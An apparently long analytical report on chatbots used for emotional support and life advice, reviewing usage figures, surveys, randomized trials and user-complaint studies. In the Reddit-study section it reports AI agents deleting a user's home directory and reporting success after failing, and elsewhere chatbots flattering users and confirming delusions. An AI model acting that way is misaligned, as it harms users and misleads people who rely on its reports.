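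In late November 2026 the New York Times reported on a leaked internal OpenAI document that put requests for life advice at about 15% of ChatGPT conversations (Sky TG24's *Se il chatbot diventa il nostro personal guru* (2026) gives the same figure). Nearly half of these conversations concerned relationships and other interpersonal problems. That would be about 7% of all conversations, nearly four times the 1.9% of messages in the earlier study. Some of the difference may be growth, and some may come from counting conversations instead of messages or from a broader definition. OpenAI has not published its method, so the causes remain unclear. According to *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal 2026), OpenAI's own staff also warned in the document that they had found ChatGPT's relationship advice could inflame users' emotions and give definite answers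 to unanswerable questions, such as whether a former partner will love someone again.

### What people tell surveys

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, conducted before a trial. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. 68% had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while only 5% had used a product designed for companionship. The 68% is presumably a share of those who reported such use, because it is larger than 33%. If so, about 22% of the adults surveyed had used general-purpose AI for these purposes, which most of the products' makers did not set out to serve. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*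 says that OpenAI did not design ChatGPT to replace human relationships, but that people may choose to use it that way.

The sample matched the census, but everyone in it had volunteered for a study that involved talking to an AI. These volunteers may be more enthusiastic about chatbots than other people of the same age and sex, and heavy AI users were 11 times as likely to have sought this kind of support.

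A second British survey produced a very similar figure but measured something different. The Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) surveyed 2,000 adults online in December 2025 and found that 31% of regular language model users used them for personal and emotional support. If half of adults were regular users, that would be about 16% of all adults. The survey also defined support broadly enough to include help with decisions, so it might count someone choosing between two job offers, which few people would call companionship.

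Respondents may also misjudge what they do. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) studied people who ask chatbots to settle subjective personal questions, such as whether a relationship is right for them. The 52 participants donated chat histories containing 140,000 prompts. They were often unaware how much they asked such questions, and many were unhappy about it once they saw the analysis. The sample is too small to show how common such misjudgement is, but the study suggests that surveys can miss personal use as well as exaggerate it.

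### Counting messages and counting people

In mid-2025, ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users sent an average of about 26 messages each per week. At that rate, 100 users send 2,600 messages a week. If 1.9% of those are about relationships or personal reflection, that is about 49 messages, which could come from two people who each confide at length or from 49 people who each ask a single question. The share of users who send such messages in a given week could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 49%, and nobody can work out the figure from the share of messages alone. The share over a year would probably be higher, because it would include people who confide only once in that time.

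*State of the Prompt* draws on a Rutgers University panel of people in the United States who agreed to share a year of their ChatGPT history. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations by 65,689 adults. Politics, government or law came up in 7.8% of the conversations, but 47% of the people had at least one such conversation.

If every panellist had the average of about 52 conversations, and each conversation had a 7.8% chance of involving politics, the chance of a person having no political conversations would be 0.922⁵², or about 1.5%. More than 98% of panellists would then have had at least one. The true figure is half that because people differ in how often they use ChatGPT and how often they discuss politics with it. Emotional conversations are probably spread unevenly in the same way.

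The Rutgers figures also depend heavily on definitions. About 10% of conversations were mainly about health, but the share rose to 22% when the researchers ran a classifier on every conversation and included emotional support. Emotional support made up a fifth of that larger group, or about 4.4% of all conversations, more than double OpenAI's figure of 1.9% of messages. The panel is independent of OpenAI, though people willing to share their chats may have less to hide than others.

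Reports often confuse the number of conversations with the number of people. The University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice* reports that Anthropic found in 2026 that users sought personal advice in about 6% of one million Claude conversations. It describes the result as tens of thousands of people, but the figure is about 60,000 conversations, and one person may account for many of them. Faisal instead reports that 6% of users sought such advice.

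### Emotional conversations and heavy users

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran 25 classifiers over more than three million conversations to find signs such as loneliness, dependence or the use of pet names. They compared a random sample of Advanced Voice Mode users with the feature's heaviest users, drawn from each day's top 1,000. Every classifier they examined found more of these signs among the heavy users, and a small number of people produced a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations. An average over all users would have hidden this small group, much as averages hid the teenagers who felt worse after browsing social media.

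The classifiers worked only in English. Their standard version flagged a whole conversation if one message qualified, which makes false alarms more likely in long chats, so for the platform data the researchers had the model judge each conversation as a whole. They also ran a short survey, and the answers from 4,076 users broadly agreed with the classifiers' results. Very heavy users reported more signs of dependence. Heavy use might make people dependent, or people who are already lonely might talk more, and the researchers can't tell which from the platform data.

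Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports a similar overall share for Claude, where 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations were emotional or personal, mostly requests for advice or coaching. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. Anthropic states that it did not design Claude for emotional support, so most of this was appropriated use. Some of it developed gradually, as it did for the office worker. Longer conversations that began as coaching or counselling occasionally turned into companionship.

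People's tone became slightly more positive between the start and end of these conversations. This is weak evidence of benefit, though Anthropic calls it reassuring. People tend to describe a problem first and discuss it in calmer language later, as Anthropic acknowledges, so their tone might improve even if the advice were useless. Anthropic also did not follow individual users over time, so it could not study dependence.

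### Rare events among very large numbers of people

Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In 0.076% of them, or about 1,100, they found a severe risk of distorting the user's view of reality, for example because Claude had confirmed a delusion. Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, such as an acute crisis, appeared in about one in 300 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

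These figures mostly measure risk, since a chatbot may confirm a user's suspicions without the user believing it. The study found signs that users had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. It treats these figures as a probable lower bound, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but overcounting could offset the missing cases. More than 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, but a model that rated every moderate case as severe would also pass that test.

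Users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe risks than to the average conversation. A developer that waited for complaints would therefore miss many of these conversations, just as hospitals miss problems that staff work around without reporting.

Sharma and colleagues consider a hypothetical chatbot with 100 million conversations a day. At the rates they found, 76,000 of those conversations would carry a severe risk of distorting reality, and about 300,000 would involve a severely vulnerable user. These estimates apply Claude's rates to a larger service that may have different users and a different model. They also count conversations, not people. Over a week, the 76,000 conversations a day could involve the same 76,000 people every day or more than half a million different people.

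OpenAI's estimates avoid that problem because they count people. In October 2025, OpenAI published the share of weekly users whose conversations showed signs of a crisis or of unhealthy attachment, and promised to test new models for emotional reliance. It had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time (De Vynck and Merrill, *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for*) and more than 900 million by April 2026 (Lagonsin, 2026, *OpenAI says weekly users top 900 million as AI reshapes work*). The last column of the table assumes that the shares stayed the same.

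| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | People among 800 million | People among 900 million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 630,000 |
| Explicit suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |

The rows can't be added together, because one person may show more than one sign. They also can't be used to calculate a yearly total. For suicidal planning, that total would be 1.2 million if the same people showed signs every week and about 62 million if they were different people each week.

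OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can substantially change these estimates. If its method wrongly flagged one user in 2,000 for psychosis or mania, about 400,000 of the 560,000 would be false alarms. The method may also miss people who hide their distress. Even so, probably at least hundreds of thousands of people in serious distress talk to ChatGPT each week, which is enough to justify testing how it responds to them.

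### What the records leave out

ChatGPT did not necessarily harm any of these people. In any group of 800 million, many would be suicidal or psychotic in a given week even if chatbots did not exist, and some of them may have been better off for having a chatbot to talk to. OpenAI knows how many people use ChatGPT, which is the kind of figure drug regulators lacked for fen-phen, but it has no equivalent of the heart scans that revealed the drug's harm. It can count how often the office worker talks about his divorce, but it can't tell that he has put off going to the doctor unless he mentions it, nor can it know whether he would otherwise have confided in a friend or in nobody.

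The companies also decide what to measure and when to publish it. Outsiders learned that life advice might account for 15% of ChatGPT conversations because an employee gave the document to a newspaper. Journalists and academics can collect conversations themselves, but rare harms need very large samples. De Vynck and Merrill's Washington Post study of 47,000 chats used conversations from the Internet Archive, and people classified a random 500 of them, according to aritang's notes on the method. About two in three samples of 500 would contain no examples of a problem that occurs in 0.076% of conversations. At the same rate, the Rutgers panel's 3.4 million conversations would contain about 2,600 examples. That would be enough for researchers outside the companies to study, and they could ask the people involved what happened next.

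## What experiments and long-term surveys of chatbot users show

Researchers can estimate what difference a chatbot makes by randomly assigning people to one chatbot, another, or none. The groups start out alike apart from chance, so a difference in loneliness a month later probably comes from the assignment. Usage records don't allow this comparison, because they can't show how the office worker would feel if he had never begun to confide in an assistant. Most trials so far have lasted two to five weeks. Other researchers have followed users for a year or more without assigning them to anything, which gives much less certainty about causes.

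### Five strengths of friendliness

The 2,028 British adults in Kirk and colleagues' survey on AI companionship then took part in the largest of these trials. The researchers, mostly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted to vary one chatbot trait, which they called relationship-seeking. A strongly relationship-seeking model jokes, professes emotions, claims experiences it has never had, and tells the user it cares how things turn out. A relationship-avoiding model is cold and formal.

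Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector to vary how relationship-seeking a model's replies were. A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, and a steering vector is another such list, added or subtracted partway through the model's computation. They trained theirs so that adding it makes relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it makes them less likely. Multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 gave them five versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Users could have undone a written instruction to be friendly, though it would have been simpler. In simulated chats where the user asked for a different manner halfway through, models working from written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while steered models shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

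The vector also affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. As its strength increased from −1.5 to 1.5, a slightly wider range than in the trial, the model's score on sycophancy tests rose from 37% to 89%. Participants with a warmer model therefore probably had a more sycophantic one too, and the trial can't separate the effects of warmth and sycophancy.

For four weeks in spring 2025, participants talked to their version of the chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday. Kirk and colleagues assigned half of them to emotional and personal topics and the other half to debates about British policy. They also gave half of the participants a model that remembered earlier conversations, which made little difference to most outcomes. In a parallel study, another 1,506 people had a single session and answered a survey about a month later.

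### Liking and wanting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to have it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes he no longer enjoys. Kirk and colleagues measured liking after every chat by asking participants how engaging and likeable the model was. Their main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated how much they agreed that they were sad the week's conversations were over.

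After the first chat, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging, on a 100-point scale, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth chat, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 0.17 points per session while ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose by 0.19. If both trends had continued at the same rate, the gap would have closed after another eleven or twelve sessions, but nobody knows whether they would have continued.

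A developer that compared two versions of an assistant by asking people to rate one chat with each would see the full 11-point advantage and release the warmer version, although most of that advantage would be gone a month later. Developers often train models on ratings of this kind. Participants rated the warm and cold versions about equally helpful throughout, so people who got a colder assistant weren't getting a less useful one.

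A single rating also can't reveal wanting, which took weeks to develop. Separation distress rose by about 2 points a week in all groups, and slightly faster with the warmer models. Over the month, it averaged 6 points higher with relationship-seeking models than with relationship-avoiding ones. But most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may be more a reaction to the ending than a steady build-up. Participants also felt less understood by the AI each week, whereas in a good friendship that feeling usually grows as the novelty fades.

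Participants who used the warmer models also expressed about 6 points more interest in seeking AI companionship in future. A single session had no such effect a month later.

At the end, the researchers told participants that the servers would be shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or finish immediately. Pay was fixed, so anyone who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. Of the participants, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high after a month of chats as after one session. Users of the coldest model also often said goodbye, so the choice is better evidence that repeated chats make people attached than that warmth does. Even the evidence about repeated chats is uncertain, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the month-long or single-session study.

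Liking, attachment and interest in future companionship all peaked at the moderate setting of 0.5, and the strongest setting put people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. The median model from 2025 matched a setting of 0.28, a little over halfway to the peak.

About 23% of participants came to like their model less while wanting it more, the pattern that worried Kirk and colleagues. They estimate one additional case for every 11 people who discussed emotional topics with a warm model instead of policy with a cold one. The result is worth following up, but it is a generous count of dependence. The main classification used only the direction of each person's trend, so someone whose sadness rose by a point counted the same as someone who was miserable without the chatbot.

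### No gain in well-being

People's growing attachment to the warm models is more concerning because the conversations did not appear to do them more good than conversations with cold models. Kirk and colleagues gave participants standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, social ties and general well-being before and after the month. They found no difference in emotional health between users of warm and cold models, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations either way. Social health differed by 0.04, which could easily be chance. These null results are informative because an effect on emotional health as large as the one Allcott and colleagues found for quitting Facebook, about 0.09, would fall outside the margin. People felt slightly better immediately after talking to a warm model, but this effect shrank over the weeks.

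The topic mattered a little. Participants who discussed their feelings for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations below that of participants who discussed policy. Compared with people who had only one session, the policy group was better off and the feelings group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues conclude that emotional conversations may be a missed opportunity more than a direct harm. The comparison between the two studies was again not randomized, and it is unclear why discussing British policy with a chatbot would improve emotional health.

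Everyone in the main trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether the office worker would be better off without one. It does suggest that a colder assistant would not leave the average user more depressed, at least within a month.

### Heavy use in the OpenAI and MIT trial

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial most often cited on whether chatbots make people lonely, and its main claim has changed. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Each person was randomly assigned to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. The first abstract claimed that these conditions affected users. The revised abstract reports no significant effect of any of them on loneliness, time with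 other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Anyone who cites the trial as proof that a chatbot's voice affects loneliness is relying on the superseded version.

Participants who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. This remaining finding is a correlation, and random assignment doesn't help explain it because participants chose how much to use the chatbot beyond the daily minimum. As with the correlation in OpenAI's platform data, lonely people may simply talk more. A third factor might also cause both the heavier use and the worse outcomes. The office worker's divorce, for example, leaves him alone in the evenings and gives him something to talk about. Researchers can adjust for how lonely people were on the first day, but a participant whose partner left in the second week would still look like someone the chatbot had made lonely.

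Guingrich and Graziano (2025) point out in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* that the associations were also small, and that Fang and colleagues' participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less over the four weeks. Fang and colleagues' study had no group that went without the chatbot, so it could not show whether either change had anything to do with ChatGPT.

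To measure the effects of heavy use, researchers would have to vary how much people use the chatbot. They could pay a random half of heavy users to use it less, much as economists paid people to leave Facebook.

### Compared with a word game or a stranger

Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Participants sent time-stamped screenshots as proof, and 155 finished. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity affected their relationships. The Replika group felt more need for company and support after one and two weeks, but not at the end.

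Participants who thought of Replika as more humanlike were more likely to report that it had helped their relationships, but they scored no differently from other participants on a separate questionnaire about their social health. They may have noticed a real benefit that the questionnaire didn't measure, or people who enjoy talking to a chatbot may credit it with benefits it didn't provide. A developer that asks satisfied users whether its product improves their lives would probably have the same difficulty telling these explanations apart.

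Replika was also less habit-forming than the games. Four weeks after the trial, 22% of the Replika users who answered a follow-up survey had kept using it for at least a few days, compared with 62% of the game players. Wordle is a demanding comparison because millions of people play it voluntarily, and the participants had not sought out a companion for themselves. Earlier studies that Guingrich and Graziano review have mixed results, in a pattern that resembles the difference between liking something and wanting it. In one, 118 people had seven short chats with a social chatbot over three weeks and found it steadily less attractive. In another, people who spent five weeks talking to general-purpose and companion chatbots about their feelings became more attached but not more dependent.

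The worry about confiding in chatbots is that people do it instead of talking to each other. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in a study of 296 first-semester university students. For two weeks, each student texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive chatbot, or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. In UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, said the team had expected the chatbot to do as well as a random student.

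The result fits the idea of a missed opportunity, because talking to Sam did no measurable harm but took time that could have gone to someone else. It may apply less to the office worker, who would have to find someone willing to hear about his divorce every night. New students are unusually open to making friends, and a texting partner at the same university might become one.

### Following users for a year or more

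Longer studies have to do without random assignment. For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the student trial, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over twelve months. Surveying the same people repeatedly let them check which came first, chatbot use or loneliness.

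Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. When they used a single question about how emotionally isolated people felt, isolated people used chatbots more for social purposes four months later, and people who used chatbots more in this way felt more isolated four months later. When they used a broader measure of social connection, less connected people also turned to chatbots, but chatbot use did not predict a later loss of connection. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

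Both measures therefore support the claim that loneliness leads people to chatbots, but only one supports the claim that chatbots make them lonelier. The broader measure is more stable, so it may have missed a real change that the single question about feelings detected. Alternatively, answers to the single question may reflect a difficult few months that led people to chatbots and then got worse. The researchers asked about breakups and house moves, but those questions would not cover a slow falling-out with a friend. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* that only 979 of the 2,149 participants completed all four surveys. If the loneliest people were the most likely to drop out, the results could be biased in either direction.

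Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used old Reddit posts instead of surveys. They identified 3,451 people who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected everything they posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum. Their comparison groups were people who posted about Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant, and others who posted about films or cute animals. They matched users who had seemed similar beforehand and compared how their language changed.

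Braghieri and colleagues used this last step, called difference-in-differences, to study Facebook's arrival at colleges. For instance, if the share of posts containing lonely language rose from 4% to 6% among Replika users and from 3% to 4% among the others, the estimated effect of Replika would be only one percentage point. Yuan and colleagues found that Replika users came to write more about other people and expressed more emotion and grief, but also used more language of loneliness and suicidal thinking.

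The assumption that both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel is less plausible here than for the colleges. The researchers also interviewed users, and *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Finnish research institute HIIT, reports that many had turned to a companion during loneliness, grief or a breakup. A bereaved person would probably write more about grief and loneliness that year with or without Replika, and matching on earlier posts can't account for a death in the week before the first chat. The study is better read as evidence that people who take up Replika are often in trouble, some of it serious, although HIIT describes it as among the first causal examinations of its kind.

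Researchers at Stanford surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a companion chatbot, and 237 of them also shared their chats. People with few friends were more likely to use it mainly for companionship, and those who did had lower well-being, especially if they used it intensively and confided a lot. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* notes that confiding in other people is usually associated with higher well-being, and reports the researchers' suggestion that a chatbot may be a "social snack" that satisfies briefly without nourishing. That could be true, but a single survey can't rule out that unhappy people have more to confide.

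Users also described their own use inconsistently. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse* reports that only 12% of users named companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51% called their chatbot a friend, companion or romantic partner. In a separate survey of 404 regular users of companion chatbots, Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes found that the amount of use did not directly predict loneliness, while neuroticism, social network size and problematic use did.

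### Handing over the effort of learning

Pupils who get an AI tutor to write out their answers are also using it in a way its designers didn't intend, and they risk losing skill. Two papers from 2026 address this use: *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (January) and *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (April), whose title states its finding.

A school could measure pupils' independent performance, meaning what they can do without the AI, with a monthly test taken without the software. Suppose a class with an AI tutor scores 90% on homework and 55% on a later test without it, while a class with no AI scores 70% and 65%. A school that looked only at homework would conclude that the tutor had raised achievement by 20 points, when the pupils who used it had learned less. Ratings of a single chat mislead developers in much the same way, because people judge the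 product while they still have its help.

Lower persistence could matter more than one bad test. A pupil who gives up sooner gets less practice, so the next problem is harder and giving up is more tempting. But the loss might fade after a few weeks of unaided work, and it might not matter to someone who doesn't need the skill. A school can check this more easily than anyone can check the effects of confiding in a chatbot, because it can assign classes at random and give them all the same test at the end of term, without relying on pupils to report how they feel.

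### What trials of this size and length can't detect

The table compares the studies of emotional use.

| Study | People | Length | What differed | Loneliness or well-being |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Warmth and topic, at random | No effect of warmth; emotional topics slightly worse than policy |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 | 4 weeks | Voice and topic, at random | No effect; heavy users did worse |
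| Guingrich and Graziano | 183 | 3 weeks | Replika or word games, at random | No effect |
| Li and colleagues | 296 | 2 weeks | Student, chatbot or journal, at random | Only texting a student helped |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 | 12 months | People's own choices | More use predicted more isolation on one of two measures |
| Yuan and colleagues | 3,451 Replika users, plus comparison groups | 2 years of posts | People's own choices | More language of loneliness and suicidal thinking |
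| Stanford | 1,131 | One survey | People's own choices | Lower among those who mainly sought companionship |

None of the trials found that a chatbot reduced loneliness more than the alternative it was compared with, and none found that it made the average person much lonelier. The worrying results come almost entirely from studies in which people chose how much to use a chatbot. This may be because unhappy people choose heavier use, or because the harm requires heavier or more prolonged use than any trial has assigned. Ten minutes a day for three weeks, for example, adds up to three and a half hours, which a heavy user might spend in one evening.

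Some of the null results are also weak evidence, because the studies were too small to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 16/*d*² people in each. Guingrich and Graziano had 78 and 77 people in their groups at the end, enough to detect a difference of about 0.45, which is very large for three weeks of chatting. Li and colleagues could detect about 0.4, and Fang and colleagues about 0.22 when comparing one voice condition with another. Adjusting for people's starting scores makes somewhat smaller differences detectable. Detecting an effect of 0.09, like that of leaving Facebook, requires about 2,000 people in each group.

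Detecting rare harms takes even more participants. About 800 people in Kirk and colleagues' main trial talked to a relationship-seeking model. Even if none of them had suffered a particular severe harm, by the rule of three its risk could be as high as 1 in 270. By comparison, OpenAI estimates that about 1 in 1,400 of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Trials will also tend to miss the worst outcomes because the people at greatest risk may be less likely to volunteer, and researchers have a duty to stop if a participant is in danger. The trials provide little evidence about children, since most recruited adults or university students.

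Finally, the researchers told participants what to do with the chatbot. This let them compare groups fairly, but it kept them from observing how users find their own purposes for it. To study a drift like the office worker's, researchers would have to give a random half of a workforce an ordinary assistant, say nothing about feelings, and follow everyone. If 5% of the people with the assistant began to confide in it and their well-being fell by 0.2 standard deviations, the group's average would fall by only 0.01 standard deviations. Detecting that would take about 160,000 people in each half. Few organisations other than the developers have that many users to assign.

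## User reports, incident databases and lawsuits

Researchers must choose what a trial will measure before it begins. Software that groups similar conversations, such as Anthropic's Clio, can find uses nobody expected, but it can analyze only what people type to the chatbot. People who complain can report harms that nobody was measuring, including harms that began after they stopped using the product.

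One Reddit user had treated a chatbot as a therapist and told it about intrusive thoughts. The user later deleted the chats and the account, but was still terrified that the conversations would leak or attract police interest. A developer could not have found this harm in its usage records, because the user had already left. The post is one of 575,000 that Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) collected for *Move Fast and Mend Things*, a study run mostly from Google and published in October.

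### Sorting 5.7 million Reddit posts

Rowe and colleagues wanted a list of AI harms as users describe them. They labelled 124 posts by hand and used them to write instructions for a small Gemini model to identify posts that described a harm from AI or serious distress about one. They ran the model on a sample of posts from active Reddit forums and picked the 1,000 forums with the highest share of such posts. They then gathered 5.7 million posts written in these forums between January 2025 and June 2026 and kept the 575,000 that the model identified.

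The model then summarised each post and reduced the summary to a few short phrases, such as "sycophancy and excessive agreement". It merged phrases that meant the same thing and arranged the 20,000 most common into 12 categories with 47 subcategories. The researchers gave it no existing list of AI risks, so that the categories would come from the posts. This precaution is limited, because a language model has probably been trained on many such lists.

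To check the filter, two researchers read 50 posts the model had kept and 50 it had rejected. Of the kept posts, 35 were about AI harm, a precision of 0.70. Only one of the rejected posts was, so the model had caught 35 of the 36 harm posts in the sample, a recall of 0.97.

The recall figure overstates how well the filter worked, because the study as a whole left out about nine posts for every one it kept. If one in 50 of the 5.1 million posts left out described a harm, the filter missed about 100,000 and correctly kept about 400,000, so its recall was nearer 0.80. That estimate depends on a single missed post, so allowing for chance, the true figure could be anywhere from just over 0.4 to almost 1. The precision figure doesn't have this problem, but it implies that about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts kept were not about AI harm. The study relied on later sorting to remove them.

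Nobody should read 575,000 out of 5.7 million as a rate of harm. Rowe and colleagues chose the forums because people complained about AI there, and 45% of the posts they kept expressed user frustration, much of it over routine faults. Another 14% concerned psychological distress. (A post could fall into more than one category.)

### What the experts' list left out

Rowe and colleagues compared their categories with the 24 types of AI risk in the MIT AI Risk Repository, which experts compiled from published research. Their categories fully covered 13 of the types, partly covered 8 and missed 3. The missing types were abstract, such as the concentration of power and the welfare of AI systems. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person writing, and few people can trace a change in the balance of power to a specific event in their own lives.

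The Reddit posts also described harms that are not on the MIT list. Delivery drivers complained about pay algorithms they could not predict, and office workers complained about having to correct the output of tools their managers had adopted too early. Others grieved for a chatbot that its maker had withdrawn or altered. Rowe and colleagues found no direct equivalent of this grief in any expert list they reviewed.

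They followed three trends over the 18 months:

- Complaints about AI agents rose steeply in early 2026, as people began letting software act on their behalf. One user came back to find that an agent had deleted their entire home directory. Others could not tell what an agent had done, because it reported success when it had failed.
- Complaints about exaggerated claims for AI, many of them from workplaces, grew steadily as a share of the posts.
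- Grief over discontinued companions came in bursts. It accounted for about 8,500 posts, or 1.5% of the total, with the largest peaks in August 2025 and February 2026, when OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o and later retired it for good.

The method may exaggerate the growth. The researchers chose the forums using posts from May and June 2026, the last two months of the period, so they were more likely to include a forum where complaints had recently risen than one where they had fallen. The bursts of grief are more convincing because they coincide with events whose dates are easy to check. Smaller bursts followed changes at Character.AI.

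Grief is especially relevant to appropriated uses. OpenAI did not build ChatGPT to replace human relationships, yet some users mourned GPT-4o in the language of bereavement. One said they had never wanted an AI friend and only missed the model's tone. Users' feelings made the product hard to change, whereas Collingridge described entrenchment mostly in terms of money and equipment. Ending a use because it harms some people may therefore hurt others.

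Rowe and colleagues report that the effect of these changes appeared in their data within days, far sooner than in incident databases. But they built their categories from all 18 months of posts and then looked for the peaks. Someone monitoring the posts in August 2025 would have had to recognise grief as a new kind of complaint among thousands of others. Detection this fast is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on events whose outcome was unknown.

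Reddit's users are also younger, more male, more American and better educated than the general population. The researchers left out comments and posts under 50 words, and they did not test how well the model handled other languages. The office worker is missing because he thinks the assistant is helping him.

### Databases without denominators

Two older collections depend mainly on published reports. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit group, invites people to submit incidents from the news, industry and academic work, and holds more than 1,600 reports. The OECD's monitor lists more than 17,000 incidents from the news. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) criticizes such databases for collecting separate news events, often about misuse, that can involve any AI system. Readers can count the events by type but will learn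 little about how a particular product behaves.

Dai and colleagues, who first posted their proposal in June 2025, want something closer to the spontaneous reporting that drug regulators use. People affected by a named system would report bad experiences with it to an administrator, which could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a regulator. The administrator would combine the reports, look for patterns, and commit to acting on certain patterns, for example by returning to an earlier version of a model. In one of their examples, clinicians report errors made by software that writes up appointments. Together, the reports may show that the software fails when patients have to take a drug on a schedule, which would be hard to tell from a single wrong note.

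Dai and colleagues' main example of informal reporting is the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025. Users posted complaints, some alarming and some very funny, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week after the complaints began. Dai and colleagues point out that this worked because the problem affected almost everyone and made entertaining posts. Complaints about a fault that harms only a few people and makes dull posts won't spread like that. They know of no public reporting system of the kind they propose in mainstream use for AI.

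| Source | Who supplies the reports | Delay | Number of people exposed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Incident Database | People who submit published incidents | Until someone publishes and submits the case | Unknown |
| OECD monitor | News outlets | Until a journalist covers the case | Unknown |
| Reddit study | Users, in their own posts | Days, if someone runs the software continuously | Unknown |
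| Aggregated individual reporting | People affected by one system | Until enough similar reports arrive | Known only if the developer discloses it |

The last column matters most when someone compares products. Suppose 300 people report that assistant A encouraged a delusion, and 100 report the same of assistant B. If A has 300 million users and B has 10 million, that is one report per million users of A and ten per million users of B, so B has the higher rate despite having fewer reports. Comparing these rates still assumes that users of both products are equally likely to report.

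Usage data would also help show whether an undesigned use is spreading. Dai and colleagues cite an analysis of posts in the main ChatGPT forum on Reddit, which found that descriptions of therapy, companionship and emotional support seemed to increase substantially after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. Someone watching the forum could have noticed this almost as it happened, three months before OpenAI published its warning about emotional reliance. But without OpenAI's records, nobody could have known whether the use was growing or people were just talking about it more.

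A formal reporting system would still miss people who are content with a harmful use, as some of Claude's users seemed to be. Dai and colleagues suggest that users' loved ones could report too, which might help. The office worker's sister could notice that he had stopped calling and was putting off the doctor, but she could report the assistant only if she knew about it.

### Two lawsuits over teenagers' deaths

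Lawsuits provide far fewer but much more detailed reports. A complaint is one side's account, usually unsworn. If the case goes ahead, however, the parties can demand each other's documents and question witnesses under oath. School districts' lawsuits revealed Meta's unpublished experiment this way. The two best-known lawsuits about chatbots each followed a teenager's suicide, and no court has established what caused either death.

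Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) summarises her allegations, which the judge had to treat as true at that stage. Garcia alleged that Sewell downloaded the app in April 2023, became addicted to it within a couple of months and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. She also alleged that he grew withdrawn and left his school basketball team, and that his parents took him to a therapist, who did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media.

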